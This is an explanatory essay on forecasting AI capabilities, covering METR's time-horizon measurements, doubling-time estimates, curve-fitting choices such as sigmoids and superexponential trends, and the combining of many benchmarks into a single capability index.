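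As models improved, fewer tasks had much effect on their measured horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lift a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said openly that it was targeting such skills in its Codex models. The critique argues that the chart measures what companies already concentrate on, and that a rival could catch up by collecting similar tasks, though it doesn't accuse any company of training for the chart. METR keeps some of its tasks private. This makes it harder for a model to have memorised the answers, but a company can still train on similar tasks.

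In January 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The tasks that METR removed or revised were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | March 2025 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
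|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random noise, with a small contribution from the new software. Apart from GPT-4's, the new estimates in the table fall inside the old intervals, which suggests the intervals are wide enough to reflect this kind of uncertainty. But the changes followed a pattern, with the older model's estimate falling and the newer models' estimates rising, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of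 difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A horizon depends on both the model and the tasks, so a forecaster who combines figures from two collections of tasks in one trend line may be plotting changes in the tasks as well as changes in AI.

The third collection of tasks came with METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. METR also set tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding.

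*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from the news site The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is more than three times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Because the two figures are based on different tasks, their ratio is less certain than either figure alone.

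### Why 16 hours was the limit

As with the no-CoT horizon, the tasks near a model's 50% point matter most, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR acknowledged in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken its contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month and solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported METR's first estimate of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Lee gives the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. A penalty on the slope would explain why the first estimate was higher, because it flattens the curve, and for a model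 that succeeds at most tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

A hypothetical example shows why the interval is so wide and extends so much further upwards than downwards. Suppose we know that a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, but it has attempted too few long tasks for us to estimate β precisely. The odds of success at one hour are 9 to 1, so the 50% horizon is 2^(ln 9/β) hours.

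| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 0.6 | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 0.4 | 45 hours | 4.1 hours |

All three curves match for one-hour tasks, but their 50% horizons differ more than sixfold. Only failures on long tasks could distinguish them. Their 80% horizons differ by a factor of two, because these lie closer to the lengths of tasks the model has been tested on. For models near the ceiling, the 80% horizon is therefore a better basis for forecasts, although the 50% horizon gets more attention.

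For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from five hours to 66, a 13-fold range, or nearly four doublings. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models, but that nobody can say by how much, or whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. Comparisons between models are probably somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because every model faces the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all their scores together. That helps with ranking two models, but it doesn't narrow the range of task lengths that either might be able to complete.

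In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 20 hours, which is above the 16-hour threshold. This model was the last one added to the version of the chart based on those 228 tasks.

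The limit was only 16 hours, even though the longest of the 228 tasks took up to 30, because there were few long tasks and nearly all of them had estimated times. If the experts had estimated every long task at twice its true length, a horizon in that range would be about twice its true value, and more runs would not reveal the error. If they had instead overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, the errors would weaken the apparent link between time and success, making the curve look flatter than it is and pushing the 50% and 80% horizons apart.

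Longer tasks solve the shortage of AI failures, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the people will fail. Estimating the time takes much less work, so a time horizon of one working week probably depends more on expert estimates, and less on measured times, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon did.

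### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

Even if the human times were measured perfectly, the logistic formula would still assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 models.

They started from a variant of the formula that METR's own staff had tried, in which each model has its own α but all share one β. This already predicted success better than METR's usual version on nearly every measure. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

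log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The only firm restriction is that it can't go down, so longer tasks never count as easier. All the models share the same *f*, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI in the same way for each model.

Their second model uses item-response theory, a statistical method used in standardised exams to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the model, each task has its own difficulty, which is usually near *f*(log₂ *t*) but can vary by task family and by individual task. Two tasks that both take an hour can therefore differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest they do. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of a task to have the same outcome.

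To compare the models fairly, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. Both new models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, but much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The reason is the shape of *f*, which is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for the AIs than one that takes two minutes. This may be because people spend many of those minutes looking things up and revising their code, while agents, as METR notes, often write the code in one go and look up less. Errors in the human times could also contribute, since Nguyen and Fithian take the times as given.

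Because of the flat stretch, two tenfold rises in the horizon can have the same height on METR's chart but require very different amounts of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubling of task length inside the stretch adds a fifth as much difficulty as a doubling outside it, and that β is 0.6. To raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, inside the stretch, a model must improve enough to multiply its odds of success on any given task by about 1.5. To raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside the stretch, the model must multiply those odds by about 7. If it started with a 20% chance on some hard task, the first improvement alone would raise that chance to 27%, and the second alone would raise it to 65%.

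By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, and most of that rise lies inside the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, as the values of α from their item-response model, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, which suggests that the chart does not exaggerate progress between 2023 and 2024. METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on all the tasks, so a local flat stretch hardly affects the estimate of the model's ability. It mainly affects the number of minutes assigned to that ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

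The match offers some reassurance that AI capability has grown steadily, but forecasting when AI will handle a month of work also requires converting ability to hours correctly for tasks much longer than any of the 228. *f* may not stay straight for those tasks. If it flattens again, a small improvement in ability will produce a large jump in horizons, and if it steepens, horizons will stall even as ability keeps growing. Fitting a straight line would not detect either change. This effect may already account for some of the rise to a working week, which could be checked by plotting the estimated difficulty of the new tasks against their human times.

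Software may also be a favourable case for this method. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, where the time a task took people had little to do with whether a model succeeded. They also cite later research that found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One can still fit a curve to such results to get a horizon, but knowing how long a new task takes a person would be little help in predicting whether an AI can do it.

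## How is a trend fitted and extended?

With a time horizon for each model, a forecaster can plot the logarithm of the horizon against the model's announcement date, fit a straight line to the points and extend it to estimate future horizons. Forecasters disagree mainly about which points to include and whether the trend will stay linear after the last one.

### From points to a doubling time

The line is an ordinary least-squares regression:

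log₂(*h*) = *a* + *b* · *d*

Here *h* is a model's 50% horizon, *d* is its release date in days, *a* sets the level of the line and *b* is its slope, in doublings per day. Least squares gives the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time is *D* = 1/*b*.

A doubling time can be estimated from just two models. On METR's original tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a 26-fold increase, or about 4.7 doublings. OpenAI released the models 877 days apart, so each doubling took about 190 days. A regression uses all the models at once, so it is less sensitive to one bad measurement. For models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Using 80% horizons instead gave almost the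 same doubling time, 204 days, because the 80% line runs below the 50% line and nearly parallel to it.

Release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, not something built into the method.

METR and Epoch AI normally fit the line only to models that set a record when they came out. A forecaster usually wants to know when any AI will be able to do a task, and a small, cheap model released this year has little bearing on that. Including such models would also make the slope depend on how many companies chose to sell. The restriction leaves few points to fit. Of the 14 models METR remeasured for Time Horizon 1.1, 11 were record-setters.

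The horizons of record-setting models tend to be overestimated, because a model can set a record through a lucky measurement, and a slightly better successor with an unlucky measurement is then left out of the fit. The overestimate is probably largest for the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain, and this would make the line a little too steep. Records can also be missing, since METR does not test every notable release. When it last updated its public chart, in May 2026, it had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

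### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

METR's best-known estimate of the doubling time is about 7 months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. For models released since 2023, the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks gave about 4 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months. A doubling time of *D* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*D*) each year, so these estimates imply very different rates of growth:

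- 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year
- 4 months: 2^(12/4) = 8 times a year
- 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

The starting year and the tasks changed across the sequence, and both have a large effect on the doubling time, so the three figures are not repeated measurements of one shrinking quantity. METR (2026) published the following doubling times with Time Horizon 1.1, all for models released up to late 2025.

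| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The two figures in the top row match partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both columns use their old horizons. In the other rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new tasks. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose new horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, the doubling time is about 190 days with the old tasks and about 150 with the new ones.

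Starting the fit later shortens the doubling time even more. In January, METR had already published a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is shorter than 3.6 months (about 110 days). So the fall from 4 months to 3.6 is not by itself evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

A late start has the advantage of leaving out models that have little in common with current agents. GPT-2 could barely follow an instruction. The disadvantage is that the slope becomes much less certain. If the points scatter around the line with standard deviation *s*, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

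SE(*b*) = *s* / √Σ(*d* − *d̄*)²

where *d̄* is the average release date. A shorter window makes each term in the sum smaller and also leaves fewer terms. If records arrive at a steady pace, a window a third as long gives a slope that is about five times as uncertain. METR gave 95% intervals for the doubling times since 2023 (107 to 161 days on the new tasks) but none for those since 2024.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra forecast the time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of 2026. The best measured model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The slope from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 because the recent trend might have been faster. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. At a four-month doubling time, five hours would grow to 40 in a year, so a forecaster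 who trusted the later data would have used Cotra's 80th percentile as the central estimate.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Suppose the best current horizon is *h* and the forecaster wants to know when it will reach *H*. On a straight line, the wait is

*t* = *D* · log₂(*H*/*h*)

If every measured horizon is too long by a factor *k*, the whole trend line is too high and the forecast date is too early by *D* · log₂(*k*), where *D* is the doubling time. This error is the same whether the target is a week of work or a year. A tenfold overestimate is 3.3 doublings, which makes the forecast just under two years too early at 7 months per doubling (METR gives about the same figure) and one year too early at 3.6 months per doubling.

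An error in *D* changes the predicted wait by the same proportion, so the forecast date is off by more when the target is further away. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes.

| Time ahead | *D* = 7 months | *D* = 4 months | *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | 102 |
| 4 years | 116 | 4,096 | about 10,300 |

A forecast that assumes a 4-month doubling time is 2.4 times as long as one that assumes 7 months after one year, and 35 times as long after four. If the starting horizon were double its true value, the forecast after four years would still be only double what it should be. Even the original interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, produces a 6.5-fold range of forecasts after four years. In 2025, METR found that fitting the line only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about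 two and a half years earlier, a slightly larger shift than a tenfold error in measuring the horizons would have caused.

Most of the problems with measuring human time affect the trend's level much more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because all the models face the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

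An error that varies with task length can bias the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger contractors, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Something similar probably happened when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The time estimates for SWE-bench assume an engineer who already knows the code. If learning the code takes an hour, a problem that takes a newcomer 70 minutes counts as 10 minutes, and one that takes nine hours counts as eight. The second problem is three doublings longer than the first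 for the newcomer, but five and a half on the SWE-bench scale. A model that progresses from one to the other would therefore seem to improve almost twice as fast on that scale.

### One line or two

A straight line fits the early data very well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, quote METR's *R*² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This supports a forecast less than it seems to, because horizons from GPT-2 to o3 span almost 12 doublings, and a line can miss the last few models by a factor of two and still have an *R*² of about 0.98. Those models matter most for the forecast, and Kwa and colleagues found that o3 already lay significantly above the long-run trend.

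Comparing curves by how well they fit past data favours complicated ones, because each extra parameter lets a curve fit the noise more closely. In its study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI therefore scored curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each of eight curves to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch applied the test to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

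Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML limits a model to five attempts and gives it no tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond such work.

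Epoch repeated the analysis with different rules for choosing models. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in the days between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held each time. The study could not settle the exact shape of the trend, because several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines. Only the two candidates that allow a break, out of eight, could represent a slowdown. Epoch's result is good evidence against a single line since 2023, but it does not test whether growth is about to level off.

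The jump between the two lines matters as much to a forecaster as the change in slope. If reasoning training lifted every model's horizon once, a single line fitted across the jump would have a steeper slope because of it, and extending that line would project the one-time gain as continuing growth. This may be one reason the windows that start in 2024, the year of the first reasoning models, give such short doubling times. Extending only the reasoning line avoids this error, but it leaves even fewer data points and assumes that the faster pace will last.

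### Could the curve flatten?

Exponential growth in the real world usually stops, so a forecaster might prefer a sigmoid, or S-curve:

*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection point, at which the curve is steepest and has reached half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to

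*h*(*t*) ≈ *L* · e^(−*k* *t*₀) · e^(*k* *t*)

Data from this stretch determine *k* and the product *L* · e^(−*k* *t*₀), but not *L* and *t*₀ separately. A ceiling twice as high with an inflection point one doubling time later fits equally well, as does a ceiling a thousand times as high with an inflection point ten doubling times later. METR rejects sigmoids because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, 2021) found that sigmoid forecasts in general fit the past impressively well but predict poorly, unless the data run from well before the inflection point to after it.

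Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and got an inflection date of 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found an inflection point far in the future.

Much of the difference may arise because METR's regression minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while this sigmoid minimises errors in the horizon itself. In the sigmoid fit, a five-minute miss counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours. The early models therefore hardly affect the curve, which mostly follows the last year or so, when horizons happened to rise by a fairly steady number of minutes per month.

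The fit also implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, and the estimate assumes that the June inflection point lies at half the ceiling. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on those tasks before the paper by Ge and colleagues appeared, though the interval was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and showed that the simple sigmoid was wrong, since even the bottom of its interval was five hours.

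Ge and colleagues' second model treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, the base model's and the one that reasoning training adds, and models each with its own sigmoid. The base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning ability in June 2026. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, with each new technique driving growth as gains from the previous one run out. Under this model, a forecaster who extends METR's straight line assumes that another advance as large as reasoning training will arrive in time to sustain the growth.

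The model stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. A plateau is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Ge and colleagues offered the model to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a firm forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible, and acknowledged that their curves had more parameters than METR's and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. The argument about stacked techniques still holds despite the failed prediction, because either one steady process or several overlapping ones could have produced the straight line in the past data.

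### If each doubling is faster than the last

Growth could also bend the other way. Suppose that the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before. The doublings take *D*, *D*(1 − *r*), *D*(1 − *r*)² and so on. The first *n* of them take

*T*(*n*) = *D* · (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*

As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches *D*/*r*, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With *D* = 4 months and *r* = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The superexponential curve reaches ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, after 26 months, while a constant four-month doubling time takes 40 months to produce the same increase.

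The date when the trend reaches infinity is very sensitive to *r*. It arrives after 80 months if *r* is 0.05 and after 27 if *r* is 0.15. These cases are hard to tell from a straight line in the early data. With *r* = 0.1, the first three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 at a constant pace. A forecaster would have to detect this five-week difference using horizon estimates whose intervals can span several doublings.

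An AI has an infinite horizon if its chance of success never falls below 50%, however long the task is, though it may still fail at some tasks. Skilled people come close to this on many projects because they notice and fix their mistakes and divide a year's work into pieces. An AI with the same skills would have an infinite horizon when compared with those people. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so for the horizon to become infinite on a particular date, its growth must become superexponential before then.

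A simple calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability *e* at each step. It completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 50% at about *n* = 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially but remains finite. Ge and colleagues cite similar work by Sinha and others, in which shrinking gains in accuracy per step still produce exponential growth in task length. The two arguments differ over whether mistakes are fatal. An agent that makes errors can keep going indefinitely only if it repairs them as fast as it makes them.

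The other main argument for superexponential growth is that better AI speeds up AI research, so the next model arrives sooner. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The trend in Anthropic's test scores became roughly twice as steep around October 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

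Even if METR is right about the cause, a trend that steepens once is a line with one change in slope. For feedback to make doubling times ever shorter, it would have to keep steepening the trend. That requires AI's contribution to research to grow fast enough to outpace both the increasing difficulty of research and the tightening limits imposed by computing power and experiments.

The horizon data have never clearly favoured the superexponential shape. For models up to March 2025, METR found that a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date, fitted much worse than an exponential. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. That counts against the values chosen for *D* and *r* more than against the shape. Later data are more favourable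 to the shape, since several accelerating curves came close to the best in Epoch's test.

METR's last two estimates of the doubling time, 4 and 3.6 months, happen to match the 10% decrease in the worked example. They don't establish that *r* = 0.1, because each is an average over many doublings and they come from different sets of tasks. To estimate *r*, a forecaster would need the lengths of successive doublings on a single set of tasks, including enough tasks that are still too hard for the newest models.

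## Can many benchmarks be combined into one forecast?

Tasks hard enough for the newest models are expensive to build and to time. Benchmark scores are almost free to a forecaster, since developers publish them with most releases. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark covers only a few years of progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) checked 60 widely used language benchmarks for saturation, measured by how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated, and keeping the test questions private made no difference. Some of the 29 may be tests on which every model is stuck at a similar low score, which this measure can't easily distinguish from solved tests.

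### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many short series into one long one. Their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predicts the score from these:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b · (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

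The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how wide a range of capability the benchmark can measure, because raising a score from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/α units of capability.

Suppose, with invented scores, that an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. Both tests have a slope of 1, and we set the easy test's difficulty to 0. The old model scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73. A third model scores 95% on the easy test, so its capability is about 3. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at about 4. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is about 5, four units above the old model's, although the two have no test in common.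 The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test.

If the third model had scored 97% instead of 95% on the easy test, the hard test and the new model would both move up by about half a unit. Real data contain many scores that link tests in this way, so each one has less influence, but scores close to 0% or 100% are always weak evidence of how capable a model is.

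Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the researchers had to set the scale. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so any steady growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption, as it is with METR's horizons.

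### How fast the combined score rises

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the researchers repeatedly dropped random benchmarks and refitted the model, the median rate was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They also looked for signs that companies train for the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

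A trend line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Ho and colleagues also searched the whole series for a change in growth rate and found one around April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their detector also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

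The published index uses larger numbers than the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, while the paper put them 0.84 units apart, so one unit is about 24 index points. The paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI later found for reasoning models and more than twice the 6 it found for other models. The trend has held so far. Starting from GPT-5, growth at the paper's rate would reach 161 points in June 2026, and Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

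### From index points to hours

A capability of 2.65 means little to anyone outside the project, so Ho and colleagues converted their scores into time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, which gives, in minutes,

*h* = e^(3.69·*C* − 4.58)

The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The horizon doubles with each increase of ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 units, or about 4.5 index points, so a convenient rule of thumb is that five points double the horizon. This should hold roughly for the 80% horizon too, which has doubled about as often as the 50% horizon.

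If 4.5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling time of just under 4 months, and a gain of 6 points a year implies about 9 months. The shorter figure is close to METR's recent estimates, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because the conversion used METR's time horizons.

Models released after the paper make a better test. The table compares horizons calculated from the formula with METR's measurements. The calculation for the two Claude models starts from their place on the published index.

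| Model | From the formula | METR, original tasks | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| o3 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 180 min | 289 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 hours | not measured | about 12 hours |

The formula puts both Claude models well below METR's central estimates, though inside its wide intervals. A likely reason is that a single score doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a Claude model's horizon should be longer than the formula predicts from its general score. An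 error of this size, a bit less than one doubling, moves a forecast by three or four months.

The paper's long-range forecast extends the trend much further beyond the data, to about 4.4 units by October 2028, and converts this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper doesn't say whether these are calendar weeks or working weeks, which changes the forecast fourfold. The formula reproduces both ends of the interval if a week has 168 hours, counting nights and weekends, and growth from GPT-5 onwards is 0.45 units a year for the lower end and 0.67 for the upper. METR counts almost exactly 168 hours as a month of work, so on this reading the forecast is for tasks that take a person about 17 months, rather than four. The central estimate of 17 weeks also looks too high, since 4.4 units convert to only 11 weeks of 168 hours.

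The same calculation shows that uncertainty about the growth rate explains the interval's entire width, so the interval includes no uncertainty about the conversion. But the forecast is about ten doublings above METR's horizon for GPT-5, which was between two and four hours. If the 3.69 were 10% smaller for models beyond GPT-5, the horizon at 4.4 units would be about half as long.

A larger risk is that the relationship between the index and horizons changes altogether. Most of the 38 benchmarks consist of short questions, and in the past, models that answered them better could also do longer tasks. Work lasting months may depend more on remembering earlier decisions and recovering from mistakes, which short questions hardly test. The index could then keep rising while horizons stalled, or an advance in memory could sharply lengthen horizons while barely moving the index. The formula already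 gives Claude Fable 5 a horizon of about 21 hours, past the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its older tasks. Checking the conversion at that level requires models that have both an index score and a horizon measured on METR's newer tasks.

### Forecasting one benchmark from a general score

A general score can also help to predict results on a particular test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. One-step forecasts fit the scores directly to release dates or training computation. Two-step forecasts first predict a general measure of capability, then use it to predict the benchmark score. The researchers tried two general measures, a statistical summary of many benchmarks and Elo ratings based on people's preferences between models' answers.

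The detour helps most with a new, hard benchmark. If every model so far has scored between 0% and 10%, the scores alone say little about when the climb will begin, whereas the general measure has years of data behind it. With the formula from Ho and colleagues, the time until a benchmark reaches 90% is

*t* = (*D* + 2.2/α − *C*) / 0.55 years

where *C* is the best model's present capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 3, and a best model at 2.65, the present score is 32% and the wait is 1.8 years. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If *D* is 0.2 too high, the predicted date is more than four months too late.

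Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026, agents with a simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. They predicted scores of 55% and 66%, respectively, on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for longer reasoning.

The lower SWE-bench forecast was indeed too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites 59.9% for GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, on a leaderboard where agents get little more than a command line. The higher forecast seems to have been somewhat too high, since Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Part of the reason for both errors may be that simple scaffolds fell less far behind elaborate ones than the researchers expected.

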